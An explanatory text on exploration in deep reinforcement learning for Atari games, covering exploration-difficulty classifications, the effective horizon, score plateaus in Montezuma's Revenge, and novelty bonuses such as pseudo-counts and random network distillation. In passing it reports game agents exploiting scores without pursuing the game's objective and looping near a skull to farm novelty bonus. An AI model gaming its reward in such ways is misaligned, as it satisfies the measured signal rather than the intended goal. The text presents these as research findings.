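Ms. Pac-Man has plenty of rewards too, but they vary greatly in size. A dot is worth 10 points, and a ghost eaten at the right moment can be worth 1,600. After clipping, both count as +1, so the agent has no reason to cross the maze for a ghost if there are dots nearby. DQN scored 13% of human level. It is hard to tell from the score alone how much of that shortfall is due to clipping, because the agent also has to explore a maze and avoid enemies. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* offers an alternative in which the agent trains on unclipped rewards and rescales the learning targets to a manageable size.

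### A classification by exploration difficulty

Bellemare and colleagues sorted the Atari games by how hard they are to explore. A game is easy if local exploration, such as DQN's occasional random moves, is enough to find a high-scoring policy, and hard if it isn't. They divided the hard games by how often rewards come:

- **Hard, with dense rewards:** Alien, Amidar, Bank Heist, Frostbite, H.E.R.O., Ms. Pac-Man, Q*bert, Surround, Wizard of Wor and Zaxxon.
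- **Hard, with sparse rewards:** Freeway, Gravitar, Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall!, Private Eye, Solaris and Venture.

They also split the easy games into those the agent plays as intended, such as Boxing, and those, such as Kung-Fu Master, where it finds a *score exploit*, a way to collect points without pursuing the game's stated objective.

The lists fit DQN's scores fairly well. Fourteen of the 17 hard games are among the 49 games from 2015. DQN exceeded the human tester on only one of those 14, Freeway, compared with 22 of the other 35. Among the hard games, the median score is 54% for those with dense rewards and 5% for those with sparse rewards.

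This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Bellemare and colleagues call their classification rough and give no numerical threshold or measurement for it. They also classified the games after DQN's scores were public, and their definition of a hard game is close to "a game where DQN's kind of exploration fails". The lists are a useful summary of experience, but they can't explain why exploration fails in a given game. Neither list includes Asteroids (7%), Bowling (15%) or Double Dunk (16%), which are among DQN's worst results.

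### The effective horizon

Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, looked for a property of the game itself that would predict success. They recorded every state, action and reward in 155 small environments: 67 from Atari games, 55 from Procgen (games with computer-generated levels) and 33 from MiniGrid (simple grid worlds). Episodes lasted between 10 and 200 decisions and had no randomness. They then trained DQN and PPO on each environment for 5 million steps. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is a popular method that adjusts a policy directly.

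Complete tables make it possible to calculate each action's value under random play, which is the average total reward if the player takes that action and then moves at random until the end. In 104 of the 155 environments, always taking the action with the highest random-play value was optimal. PPO found an optimal policy in 80 of those 104 (77%), but in only 15 of the other 51 (29%).

Random play is a good guide to which moves are better, even in Breakout, where it scores terribly. A random player who has just returned the ball will, on average, score more from there than one who has just missed it.

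The *effective horizon* is a measure of how much work it takes to find the right moves in this way. Laidlaw and colleagues define it through a simple algorithm called Greedy Over Random Policy (GORP). At each decision, GORP tries every possible series of the next k actions and follows each series with random play to the end of the episode. It does this m times per series and averages the totals. Then it fixes the first action of the best series and moves on to the next decision. With T decisions per episode and A actions to choose from, the whole procedure takes

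T² × Aᵏ × m

steps of play. Let m_k be the smallest m that gives GORP at least an even chance of finding an optimal policy when it looks k actions ahead. The effective horizon is

H = the minimum over k of (k + log_A m_k),

and the cost of the procedure with the best k and m is T² × A^H. A low H means that a short search plus a few random games will do, and an H close to T means that GORP has to try nearly everything.

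For example, a game might have ten decisions with four actions each, only one of which is right. After a mistake, the player earns no more points. If each right action earns a point, one random game per action is enough to find the right one, because the right first action always returns at least 1 and the others return 0. So k = 1, m = 1 and H = 1, and GORP needs 100 × 4 = 400 steps.

Now suppose the game gives only one point, after ten correct actions. After a correct first action, random play gets the other nine right once in 4⁹ = 262,144 tries. GORP needs roughly that many random games per action, so H is about 1 + 9 = 10 and it takes about 105 million steps.

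This game becomes a miniature Pitfall! if one of the wrong first actions ends it safely with 0 points and every other mistake loses a point. The right first action then has a value of almost −1 under random play, so GORP with k = 1 takes the action that quits, no matter how many random games it plays. It has to search all ten moves ahead to find that reaching the prize scores more than quitting.

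Delay alone doesn't raise H. If the first version of the game gave all its points at the end, the totals would be the same and H would still be 1. This is consistent with the Skiing result because Laidlaw and colleagues don't discount or clip future rewards in their calculations, while DQN does both.

Freeway has three actions, and for its first 50 decisions H is at most 10.2. By the formula, GORP then needs no more than about 184 million steps, compared with a worst case of about 10²⁵ for a game of that size. DQN and PPO each needed fewer than 1.5 million steps, so even the lower estimate was far too high for them.

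### How well does it predict success?

Across the environments each algorithm solved, the rank correlation between the training time predicted from H and the actual training time was 0.81 for PPO and 0.74 for DQN. (A value of 1 would mean that H puts the environments in the right order.) The best of the older measures, which depends on how many steps ahead a player must consider rewards, had correlations of 0.69 and 0.58. Using one algorithm's training time to predict the other's gave 0.77, so H was about as good a predictor as training a different agent.

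H also predicted whether an algorithm would find an optimal policy within 5 million steps. With the best cutoff, the prediction was right 86% of the time for both PPO and DQN, but this was a bigger improvement over the alternatives for PPO. PPO solved 95 of the 155 environments, so always guessing "success" would be right 61% of the time, and the best older measure reached 75%. DQN solved 117, so always guessing "success" would be right 75% of the time, and two older measures reached 85%.

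The results were also mixed when the team added intermediate rewards to the MiniGrid environments and tried to predict how much faster the agents would learn. The correlation was 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN. The older measure did much better for DQN, at 0.70.

The test's biggest limitation for Atari is that it used shortened games. An optimal policy for the opening of a game may be a poor guide to the full game, which requires thousands of decisions. Laidlaw and colleagues also ran GORP on full-length, deterministic versions of the seven games from the 2013 DQN paper. GORP beat both PPO and DQN in two games and at least one of them in three others. But none of the seven is on Bellemare and colleagues' list of hard games with sparse rewards, so this comparison doesn't cover the games where DQN fails most completely.

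GORP also depends on determinism, because it finds a fixed list of actions and returns to a situation by replaying the moves that led there. Sticky actions would disrupt this replay. A follow-up, *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (2023), extends the measure to environments with randomness. The original measure also does not account for generalisation, the ability of a network to apply what it learned on one screen to similar ones.

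The effective horizon, H, describes agents that explore at random, and different games may be hard for other agents. In *Emergence of Exploration in Policy gradient reinforcement learning via Retrying*, Nishimori, Parmas and colleagues (2026) get an agent to explore by training it for the best result of several tries. Calculating H exactly also requires a complete table of a game's states, which isn't feasible for full-length Atari games such as Montezuma's Revenge.

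## Why do scores on Montezuma's Revenge stay near zero and then jump?

An agent scores nothing in Montezuma's Revenge until it has passed several obstacles in a row, and random moves rarely get past all of them. The agent can therefore get much better at each obstacle without its score changing, then gain hundreds or thousands of points after one more modest improvement. This explains the long stretch at zero fairly well, but it is less convincing for agents that leave the first room and stall again at around 6,600 points. Those agents may stall for a different reason, which is that learning about one part of the game disrupts their play in another.

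### The route to the first key

The game has three levels of 24 rooms each, and play begins near the top of a pyramid of rooms. Joe, the player's character, starts on a platform with two locked doors nearby. The key that opens them hangs beyond several obstacles. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) lists the moves needed to reach it: climb down a ladder, jump onto a pole (a rope in other papers), jump to a raised platform, climb down a second ladder, walk left, jump over a patrolling skull, and climb a third ladder. Joe then has to go back past the skull and up to a door. The key is worth 100 points and opening the door 300, for a total of 400.

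The number of actions depends on where the skull is and how directly Joe moves. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) says that rewards in this game are hundreds of steps apart even under optimal play. DQN makes 15 decisions a second, so 200 steps take about 13 seconds.

Joe dies if he touches the skull or falls. He has five lives, and after each death he reappears in the same room. The skull vanishes after one collision, so an agent can give up a life to clear the path. *Reinforcement Learning via Reasoning from Demonstration* (2020) removes this shortcut by counting any lost life as a failure, and notes that its results may not be comparable with those of agents that are allowed to use all five.

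### What DQN learns from a memory full of zeros

Suppose every step in DQN's replay memory has a reward of 0. The target for each update is then 0.99 times the highest estimate for the next screen. Estimates of zero for every action on every screen match these targets exactly, so training pushes the network toward them. Leftover errors then determine which action has the highest estimate. The skull doesn't affect the estimates either, because losing a life doesn't lower the score.

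Montezuma's Revenge also doesn't penalize the agent for standing still. *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay* points out that an idle agent just fills its memory with useless steps. In Breakout or Pong, a player who does nothing soon loses a life or a point, which the agent can learn to avoid.

Published figures on how rare the first reward is seem to conflict. *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (Osband, Blundell and colleagues, 2016) reports that DQN never received a reward in 200 million frames, or 50 million decisions. But *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (Salimans and Chen, 2018) says random play earns about one reward per half a million steps, a rate that would give DQN around 100 rewards. Burda and colleagues give a similar rate and add that a random agent leaves the first room every few million steps.

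The likely explanation is that DQN plays at random only at the start of training. Later, it chooses nine moves in ten using its estimates, which contain no information about the key. If the estimates happen to be highest for walking into a wall, Joe spends most of his time at that wall, and the occasional random move doesn't take him far.

Even if DQN reaches the key once by chance, it might not learn from it. DQN samples 32 stored steps for every four decisions, so it trains on each step about eight times on average before discarding it. Those eight small updates have to compete with updates from millions of samples that contain no reward. Osband and colleagues saw something similar with their own agent, bootstrapped DQN, which reached the key after 20 million frames but didn't properly learn from it. They suggest that prioritised replay, which repeats surprising steps more often, might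 have helped.

### An illustration with five stages

Salimans and Chen write the probability of reaching the key as a product of five probabilities: getting down the first ladder, down the rope, down the second ladder, over the skull, and up the third ladder. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent passes each stage with the same probability q and that any failure ends the episode. It then reaches the key with probability q⁵ and needs 1/q⁵ episodes on average to reach it once. The table also shows the probability of reaching the key at least once in 10,000 episodes.

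| Chance per stage, q | Average episodes per key | Chance of any key in 10,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3,200,000 | 0.3% |
| 0.10 | 100,000 | 10% |
| 0.15 | 13,169 | 53% |
| 0.20 | 3,125 | 96% |
| 0.25 | 1,024 | 99.99% |

From the first row to the fourth, q quadruples, so the wait becomes 4⁵ = 1,024 times shorter. A researcher who improved q by 0.05 a year and ran 10,000 episodes each year would probably report a score of zero for the first two years, even though q was rising steadily. By the fourth year the agent would almost certainly find the key, and a learning method that could use that experience would then raise the score quickly.

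The same arithmetic makes scores rise abruptly during learning. When an agent's success rate at each stage rises from 50% to 90%, the share of episodes in which it gets the key rises from 3% to 59%.

The real stages are neither equally hard nor independent, and Joe has five lives, but the chances of passing each stage still multiply. The illustration also assumes that an agent can get better at the stages before it has ever seen a reward. DQN can do this only by accident, but an agent with a better exploration method, such as a bonus for unfamiliar screens, can learn to get further before its first reward.

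### Osband's chain

Osband and colleagues study a simpler problem that can be analyzed exactly. An agent starts near the left end of a chain of N states and moves left or right. The left end gives a small reward and the right end a large one. Each episode lasts N + 9 steps, which is enough to reach the right end if the agent doesn't wander much. They count the problem as solved after 100 episodes with the best possible total reward.

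Any agent that explores by adding random moves one at a time needs, on average, at least

99 + 2^(N−11)

episodes to solve the chain. This lower bound is 611 episodes for N = 20 and about 524,000 for N = 30. Every additional state roughly doubles the wait once the chain is long. In the experiments each agent had 2,000 episodes, which is less than the bound for any chain of 22 states or more.

Bootstrapped DQN handles much longer chains. It keeps several value estimates in one network, picks one at the start of each episode, and follows it to the end. One of them may overrate the unexplored right-hand side, and when the agent picks that one, it heads right for the whole episode. A version that picked a new estimate at every step failed on long chains, like the other methods. Both versions had the same network and the same variety of estimates, so the difference in results came from following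 one estimate for many steps.

In *deep sea*, a two-dimensional relative of the chain, the agent drops one row of an N × N grid at each step and moves left or right. It reaches the reward only if it moves right at every step, so a random agent succeeds with probability (1/2)^N, as *Uncertainty-sensitive Learning and Planning with Ensembles* (2019) explains. *Efficient Exploration via Epistemic-Risk-Seeking Policy Optimization* (2023) reports that a standard policy-learning agent couldn't solve grids deeper than about 14 within 100,000 episodes. Bootstrapped DQN learned small grids quickly but suddenly failed above a size of about 50. So with a fixed amount of training, even the better method has a fairly sharp limit. If a new method moves that limit past the difficulty of a particular game, the score on that game jumps from zero.

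A neural network can make these problems much easier than the formulas suggest. If the same button always moves the agent right, a network that learns to press it in a few states will tend to press it everywhere. *Efficient exploration with Double Uncertain Value Networks* (2017) found that ordinary ε-greedy exploration solved such a chain. Deep sea prevents this shortcut by randomising which button moves the agent right in each square. Montezuma's Revenge is probably in between, since ladders work the same way throughout the game but each room has its own layout.

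### Three kinds of jump

A "jump" in score can mean a change within one training run, a difference between runs of the same method, or a rise in the best published score, and each needs separate evidence.

Within a run, the agent's score stays flat for millions of frames and then climbs as it learns from its first rewards. Published curves often obscure this pattern because they average several runs. If ten runs jump at different times, their average rises gradually, even though no single run did.

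Runs of the same method can differ only in the *random seed*, the number that determines the network's initial weights and the random moves. In the illustration, an agent with q = 0.15 finds the key in about half of all runs, so half the seeds might end with a good score and half with zero. Real results vary similarly. OpenAI's *Reinforcement learning with prediction-based rewards* describes an experiment in which only one run in ten passed the first level, with a best score of 17,500. Burda and colleagues also found that an average over five seeds differed greatly from a later average over ten. They attributed the difference mainly to discrete choices, such as whether the agent goes left or right out of the first room, though they had also changed some of the code.

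Record scores can jump because of a better method, a lucky seed, a longer run or a different way of reporting. Salimans and Chen's comparison table lists 6,600 points for the 2016 agent of Bellemare and colleagues, but that was its best single game, and its average was around 3,700. A series that used the average for this agent and the best game for the next could show a large jump without any progress. Debugging also matters. According to OpenAI, small coding details made the difference between an agent that never left the first room and one that could finish the level.

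### When one skill gets in the way of another

In *Ray Interference*, Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019) propose an explanation for plateaus that doesn't depend on rare rewards. They divide an agent's performance into components, such as its skill in different rooms. Plateaus appear when two conditions hold together: improving one component makes another worse, because both depend on the same weights, and the agent learns slowly where it performs badly, because it produces few successes there to learn from.

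Their smallest example has two situations and two buttons. Button 1 earns a point in situation 1, and button 2 earns a point in situation 2. Let J₁ and J₂ be the agent's chances of pressing the right button in each. The policy includes one shared weight that raises the preference for button 1 in both situations, so it helps in one and hurts in the other. If the agent learns from its own play in very small steps, J₁ changes at the rate

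2J₁²(1 − J₁)² − J₁(1 − J₁)J₂(1 − J₂)

and the rate for J₂ is the same with the subscripts swapped.

Suppose the agent starts with J₁ = 0.5 on one skill and J₂ = 0.1 on the other. At first, J₁ rises at a rate of about 0.10 while J₂ falls at about 0.006. J₂ drops to about 0.08 before it starts to rise, and by then J₁ has passed 0.8. When J₁ is near 0.9 and J₂ is back at about 0.1, total performance rises at a rate of only 0.016, about a sixth of the initial rate. Total performance then speeds up again as J₂ improves, so the learning curve has a flatter stretch in the middle. A very flat stretch is more likely when the two skills start out more unequal.

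The plateaus disappear if either condition is missing. Schaul and colleagues removed the conflict by training separate networks, or removed the agent's dependence on its own successes by telling it the right answers. In a version with eight situations, most runs learned about three components together and the remaining components one at a time. The time needed to escape each successive plateau grew exponentially.

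All of these experiments use toy problems. Schaul and colleagues conjecture that plateaus on Atari have the same cause, and they give the rooms of Montezuma's Revenge and the separate skills of Ms. Pac-Man as examples. The theory also applies best to agents that learn only from their current policy. DQN also learns from older experience and always makes some random moves. In the toy problem, making 10% of actions random was enough to weaken the second condition.

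### The Memento experiment

Fedus, Ghosh and colleagues (2020), in *On Catastrophic Interference in Atari 2600 Games*, tested for interference in the games themselves. They added a novelty bonus to Rainbow, a version of DQN that combines several later improvements. This agent quickly reached 6,600 points in Montezuma's Revenge and then stalled.

The team copied the agent and started every episode of the copy from the position where the original had stalled. The copy had its own weights, so its learning couldn't damage the original's play in the earlier rooms. The copy reliably got further, with a maximum score of 14,500. An agent with fresh random weights also got past the plateau from the same position, so the progress didn't depend on what the original had learned. The team named the setup after *Memento*, a film about a man with amnesia.

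Two simpler remedies, longer training and a network with twice the capacity, did not reliably get the original agent past 6,600 points. Fedus and colleagues conclude that exploration wasn't the obstacle, since the agent's replay memory already contained steps from beyond the plateau.

They then repeated the experiment across the Atari games without the novelty bonus, choosing the starting position automatically as the first point where a stored game reached its highest score.

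| Change | Median improvement in score |
|---|---|
| New Rainbow agent from the plateau | 25% |
| New DQN agent from the plateau | 17% |
| Original Rainbow, trained for 400 million frames instead of 200 million | 3.3% |
| Original Rainbow with a network of double capacity | 7.4% |

The new Rainbow agent improved the score in 75% of the games. Two details are less certain because the paper's main text and appendix disagree. The main text gives a median gain of 7.4% from doubling the network, but the appendix reports no gain. The main text also lists Private Eye among the games where the copy improved, but the appendix shows a slight decrease, attributed to the game's countdown timer.

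The experiment changes more than interference, though. A copy that starts at the plateau spends all its play on the new part of the game, while the original has to get through the earlier rooms every time and may die on the way. Doubling the original's training doesn't make up for this if most of the added frames also go to the early rooms. The steps in the original's memory show that it sometimes got past the plateau, but not that it did so often enough to learn from. And no single network in the experiment scored 14,500 from the start of the game.

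A second test by Fedus and colleagues gives more direct evidence. They divided each game into segments by current score, trained the network on one segment, and measured how its prediction errors changed in the others. In Pong, training on one segment generally reduced errors everywhere. In Montezuma's Revenge, training on any of the first five segments increased errors in the other four. Breakout also showed interference, especially in earlier segments after training on later ones. The test compares errors on stored steps, so it doesn't depend on where an agent starts.

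Interference could do a lot of damage in a game with many stages in a row. An agent that passes each of 20 obstacles 99% of the time gets past all of them in 82% of its attempts. If learning about a new room lowers its chance of passing each obstacle to 95%, it gets past all 20 in only 36% of attempts. The agent then reaches the new room less often, just as it is starting to learn about that room.

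### What else holds agents back

Poor exploration only partly explains why agents get stuck in the first room. Burda and colleagues trained PPO, without any novelty bonus, on nearly 2 billion frames of Montezuma's Revenge, and it averaged 2,497 points. That is about ten times as much play as DQN had, and enough for purely random moves to find the key about 1,000 times. An agent can therefore get out of the first room through chance discoveries if it makes enough of them and learns from them. What it learns also depends on the discount factor. A reward 300 decisions away counts for 5% of its full value at DQN's discount factor of 0.99, but 74% at the 0.999 this PPO agent used. In tests with a novelty bonus, raising the discount factor for game points from 0.99 to 0.999 greatly improved scores.

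OpenAI's *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a single demonstration* (2018) still argues that exploration is the harder problem. As evidence, it reports that OpenAI trained an agent on games that started from points in a human's recorded game, which removed most of the need to explore. A single network then learned a route worth 74,500 points. The network was larger than usual and trained for about 50 billion frames, and some runs failed. Even so, its success suggests that interference makes a long route hard to learn but not impossible.

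The layout of the first level is another difficulty. The level has four keys and six doors, and any key opens any door but works only once. The last room is behind two doors, so the agent has to arrive there with two keys. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) calculates that finishing the level requires collecting at least three keys and visiting at least 15 of the 24 rooms. On the way, the agent passes easier doors that would give it points immediately. An agent that has learned that opening doors gives points will use its keys too early and be unable to finish the level, however well it handles the ladders and skulls.

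## How do novelty bonuses find rewards that random play misses?

A novelty bonus is extra reward that an agent gives itself for reaching unfamiliar situations, which lets it learn long before it scores a point. In Montezuma's Revenge, a bonus published in 2016 increased the number of rooms DQN reached from two to 15, and later bonuses raised average scores to between 8,000 and 10,000 points. But on most other hard-exploration games, a strong agent without a bonus has often done about as well as one with it.

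### Counting visits

In a game with few states, the agent can count its visits N(s) to each state s and add a bonus of

β / √N(s)

to the game's own reward, where β sets the size of the bonus. With β = 1, the bonus is 1 on the first visit, 0.5 on the fourth and 0.1 on the hundredth. The square root comes from statistics. The error in an average of N random samples shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so the bonus follows how much the agent may still have to learn about the state. As Bellemare and colleagues explain, a bonus of this form comes with a guaranteed limit on how much reward the agent loses while it learns. A 2009 proof by Kolter and Ng rules out such a guarantee for bonuses that shrink as fast as 1/N.

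Q-learning treats the novelty bonus like any other reward and raises the estimated value of the moves that led to it. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent that happens to reach the foot of the first ladder earns a bonus and learns to climb down on purpose. That bonus shrinks with repeated visits, so the largest remaining bonuses are a little further along the route. The agent can therefore learn the route one stage at a time, without first having to complete it by luck.

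Plain counts fail on images because they treat every distinct screen as a separate state. If Joe could be in 1,000 places in the first room and the skull in 100, that room alone would have 100,000 distinct screens. Most of the screens an agent sees would have a count of zero or one, even after a long time in the same room. Nearly every step would earn the same large bonus, so the bonus would not guide the agent toward new places.

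### Pseudo-counts from a density model

Bellemare and colleagues replaced the count with an estimate from a *density model*, a program that assigns each screen a probability based on the screens it has seen so far. Let ρ be the probability of a screen just before the model learns from it, and ρ′ the probability just after. If the model worked like a table with N̂ visits to this screen out of n̂ visits in total, these would be

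ρ = N̂ / n̂ and ρ′ = (N̂ + 1) / (n̂ + 1).

Solving the two equations for N̂ gives the *pseudo-count*:

N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

For example, if the probability rises from ρ = 2.0% to ρ′ = 2.1%, the pseudo-count is 0.02 × 0.979 / 0.001, or about 19.6. Training on a familiar screen once more hardly changes the model, so ρ′ is close to ρ and the pseudo-count is high. The model also generalises, so after many screens with Joe on the ladder, a screen with Joe one pixel lower already has a fairly high pseudo-count.

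The density model was crude. It shrank each screen to 42 × 42 pixels in eight shades of grey, predicted each pixel from up to four of its neighbours, and multiplied the 1,764 probabilities together. The team tested it in Freeway with a scripted player that alternately waited and walked for 250,000 frames at a time. By the end, the chicken had been at its starting position about 140,000 times and at the top of the screen 1,285 times. The pseudo-count for the top was almost zero at the first crossing, grew roughly in line with the real count, and stayed below the pseudo-count for the starting position. But both pseudo-counts were only a fraction of the real counts, and their ratio was also wrong, so pseudo-counts are more reliable for ranking screens by familiarity than for counting visits.

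The bonus in the main experiment was 0.05 / √(N̂ + 0.01), where N̂ is the screen's pseudo-count. For a new screen, the bonus is 0.5, half of a clipped game reward. It falls to about 0.05 at a pseudo-count of 1 and 0.005 at 100.

The team added this bonus to Double DQN and ran it five times on Montezuma's Revenge. After 50 million frames, the agent with the bonus had visited 15 of the first level's 24 rooms, compared with two for the agent without it. The average score with the bonus was 2,461 after 50 million frames and 3,439 after 100 million. One run consistently reached 6,600.

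Scores also depended heavily on whether losing a life ended the episode. The same team added the bonus to A3C and trained it for 200 million frames with sticky actions. The agent averaged 1,127 points when episodes continued after a lost life, but only 143 when each lost life ended the episode, as in DQN's original training.

### A better density model and a faster learning rule

In *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models*, Ostrovski, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) asked whether a more accurate density model would improve exploration. They used PixelCNN, a neural network that predicts each pixel from the ones before it, row by row. They made the network much smaller because the full version would have been too slow to run at every step. DQN reached a higher peak score with the new pseudo-counts than with the old ones on 52 of 57 games.

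On Montezuma's Revenge, however, the older model scored higher than PixelCNN. Over 150 million frames and three runs, its average peak score was 3,706, compared with 2,514 for PixelCNN. With the novelty signal scaled up 10 to 100 times, some runs peaked at 6,600, but large bonuses could also make play less stable. The agent's total reward per step was capped at 1, so an oversized bonus pushes the reward to the cap on almost every screen, and the reward no longer distinguishes new screens from old ones.

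In both projects, the DQN agents with a bonus used a *mixed Monte Carlo* update. Its target combines the usual Q-learning target with the total discounted reward that the agent actually collected in the rest of the episode. Ostrovski and colleagues tested DQN with the bonus, with the mixed update, with both and with neither. On the hardest games with sparse rewards, the bonus and the mixed update each achieved little alone, but together they produced rapid progress.

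The likely reason is that Q-learning passes value back one step at a time, so the bonus for a new room may fade before any of its value reaches the room where the episode began. The Monte Carlo part of the update passes value back over the whole episode at once. Bellemare and colleagues had similarly found that, without the mixed update, their agent still explored much more than plain DQN, but its value estimates became unreliable and its performance quickly deteriorated.

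### Random network distillation

*Random network distillation* (RND), the method of Burda and colleagues, needs no density model. It uses two neural networks that both take the current screen as input. The *target* network has random weights that never change, so it turns each screen into a fixed but meaningless list of numbers. (It has nothing to do with DQN's target network.) The *predictor* network trains on the screens the agent visits and tries to reproduce the target's output f(s). The bonus is the squared error of its attempt f̂(s):

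‖f̂(s) − f(s)‖²

Neural networks usually make smaller errors on inputs like those they have trained on, so the bonus falls as a screen becomes familiar. The team checked this by training a predictor on images of handwritten zeros mixed with images of one other digit. Its error on new images of the other digit fell as that digit's share of the training images rose.

*Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) criticises the method because the prediction error isn't a count. The error shrinks at a rate that depends on how the predictor learns, with no formula like 1/√N to describe it. The size of the errors also varies between games and during training, so Burda and colleagues divide the bonus by a running estimate of the spread of bonus totals.

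The agent also keeps separate value estimates for game points and novelty bonuses, because the two should be treated differently when a game ends. The bonus estimates include bonuses from later games. If they stopped when the game ended, the agent would learn to avoid dangerous places, which in Montezuma's Revenge are often on the way to new rooms. The estimates for game points cover only the current game, because otherwise the agent could learn to take an easy early reward, die on purpose and start again.

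The agent was trained using PPO, with sticky actions. After 1.97 billion frames, it averaged 8,152 points in Montezuma's Revenge with the bonus and 2,497 without it, apparently over three runs each. In a larger experiment, with 1,024 copies of the game running at once and about 16 billion frames in total, it averaged 10,070 points.

Some agents trained on the bonus alone, without the game's points. In the best setting, four of the five runs still had a best game of 6,700 points, and one run found 21 rooms. The agent earns points along the way by collecting the keys it needs to open doors to new rooms.

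The bonus can also lead to odd behaviour. Once the agent had collected all the points it could reliably get, it often jumped back and forth over a skull or moved in and out between laser gates. The team suggests that these moments still earn a bonus because they are hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's experience. The bonus was too weak to make the agent save its keys for the last two doors of the level, which it finished only occasionally.

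### The noisy-TV problem

Many earlier bonuses rewarded the agent for its error in predicting the *next* screen. This works badly when part of the game is random. In the standard thought experiment, an agent finds a television that shows static. It can never predict the next image, so its error stays high and it keeps watching to collect the bonus.

Burda and colleagues produced a real case of this when they changed the predictor's task from describing the current screen to describing the next one and left the rest of the method alone. The average score in Montezuma's Revenge was only 400. The agent ended up moving back and forth between two rooms, because sticky actions made it impossible to know whether the next step would take the player's character across the boundary.

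RND avoids this trap because the right answer depends only on the current screen. It can still suffer if the television shows an endless variety of new pictures, since each one is unfamiliar. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, propose a bonus for learning instead of error, which they call *learning progress monitoring*. One model predicts the next screen. A second model estimates how large the first model's error would have been before its latest update. The bonus is

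log(expected old error) − log(current error).

If an update cuts the first model's error on an event from 0.10 to 0.05, the bonus is log 2, or about 0.69. With static, the error stays at 0.10, so the bonus is zero. A screen that the model already predicts well also gets no bonus, because its predictions have no room to improve.

In a test on Mountain Car, a simple driving task, Hou and colleagues added an action that replaced the agent's observation with random numbers. The share of possible situations that their agent visited fell from 76.5% to 67.0%, while RND's share fell from 45.5% to 28.0%. But without the noise, four of the other methods explored more than theirs.

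The evidence from Montezuma's Revenge is more limited. The new method reached what the team calls non-trivial performance within 20 million steps, while RND needed 50 million according to the text and more than 40 million according to a figure caption. The team reports neither a score nor the number of runs in the text. Burda and colleagues' main experiment lasted about 490 million steps, so this comparison covers only the early part of learning. The team apparently added no noise to this game either. If so, the result measures learning speed rather than resistance to distraction.

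### Do the gains carry over to other games?

The table shows six hard-exploration games. The DQN scores, from Ostrovski and colleagues, are average peaks within 150 million frames. The PPO and human scores are from Burda and colleagues, with PPO scores averaged at the end of training, after about 2 billion frames.

| Game | DQN, older pseudo-counts | DQN, PixelCNN pseudo-counts | PPO, no bonus | PPO with RND | Average human |
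|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitar | 498 | 859 | 3,426 | 3,906 | 3,351 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 3,706 | 2,514 | 2,497 | 8,152 | 4,753 |
| Pitfall! | 0 | 0 | 0 | −3 | 6,464 |
| Private Eye | 8,359 | 15,807 | 105 | 8,666 | 69,571 |
| Solaris | 2,864 | 5,502 | 3,387 | 3,282 | 12,327 |
| Venture | 82 | 1,356 | 0 | 1,859 | 1,188 |

RND clearly helped PPO in Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Venture, but not in Pitfall! or Solaris. In Gravitar, PPO without a bonus scored four times as much as DQN with PixelCNN pseudo-counts, so the agent and the length of training mattered far more than the bonus.

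A bonus can also lower scores, because an agent rewarded for reaching new screens may pass up points to get to them. In Bellemare and colleagues' tests with A3C, the bonus raised the score in Zaxxon from 121 to 7,956 but lowered it in Up 'n Down from 34,363 to 8,706. Across the 60 games, A3C without the bonus scored best on 26, A3C with the bonus on 24, and DQN on most of the rest.

Comparisons between papers can't separate the effect of the bonus from that of the agent. In *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019), Taïga, Fedus and colleagues therefore added several bonuses to the same agent, Rainbow, and trained every version for 200 million frames with sticky actions and five random seeds. The bonuses included both kinds of pseudo-count, RND, and a next-screen prediction error designed to ignore things the agent can't affect. For comparison,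 they also trained Rainbow with ordinary ε-greedy exploration and with NoisyNets, which explores by adding noise to the network's weights. They tuned every method except NoisyNets on Montezuma's Revenge, then used the same settings on the other games.

In Montezuma's Revenge, ε-greedy exploration did poorly, while novelty bonuses consistently brought the agent to 2,500 points. The oldest bonus, the 2016 pseudo-count, reached about 5,000 and matched the newer ones. But on five of six hard-exploration games, the bonuses did no better than ε-greedy, and in Gravitar ε-greedy was well ahead. On easy games, random network distillation (RND) only matched ε-greedy, and pseudo-counts made the agent worse in every game tested except Seaquest.

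*On Bonus Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (Taiga and colleagues, 2020) concludes that recent gains in Montezuma's Revenge may come more from changes in the agents' architecture than from better exploration. It adds that good results on a single game may have hidden the real pace of progress in exploration research.

The 2019 comparison is somewhat unfair to RND. Taïga and colleagues used only its bonus, left out other parts of the method, such as estimates of future bonuses that continue past the end of a game, and trained for about a tenth as many frames. They acknowledge that Burda and colleagues found the omitted parts critical, but expect that those parts might help the other bonuses too. Still, the results are good evidence that newer bonuses weren't clearly better than older ones, and that success in Montezuma's Revenge is a poor predictor of success in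 other games.

Bonuses may still matter in Montezuma's Revenge, where Rainbow did poorly without one. *Count-Based Exploration with the Successor Representation* (2018) supports this. It compares a modified DQN with and without a bonus, and the bonus made a big difference in Montezuma's Revenge. The other modifications, including the mixed Monte Carlo update, had no effect there but greatly improved the scores in Gravitar and Venture. The bonus seems to matter most where random play finds almost no reward. In other games where DQN did poorly, a better learner may be enough.

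### Never Give Up and Agent57

Two DeepMind agents from 2020, developed by teams led by Adrià Puigdomènech Badia, address two weaknesses of these bonuses. The bonuses fade permanently, and they can hinder the agent on games that don't need them.

The first agent, Never Give Up, measures novelty on two time scales. Within each episode, it stores the situations it has visited in a memory and gives a high bonus for a screen unlike any stored there. This works much like a 1/√N count bonus for the current episode. The memory starts each episode empty, so the agent is rewarded again for passing through rooms it knows from earlier episodes. The agent then multiplies this bonus by a factor between 1 and 5, computed with RND, that is larger for screens that have been rare throughout training.

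The agent compresses screens before comparing them, using a network trained to predict which action led from one screen to the next. This training doesn't reward the network for keeping details that the player can't affect, so the compressed screens would leave out most television static.

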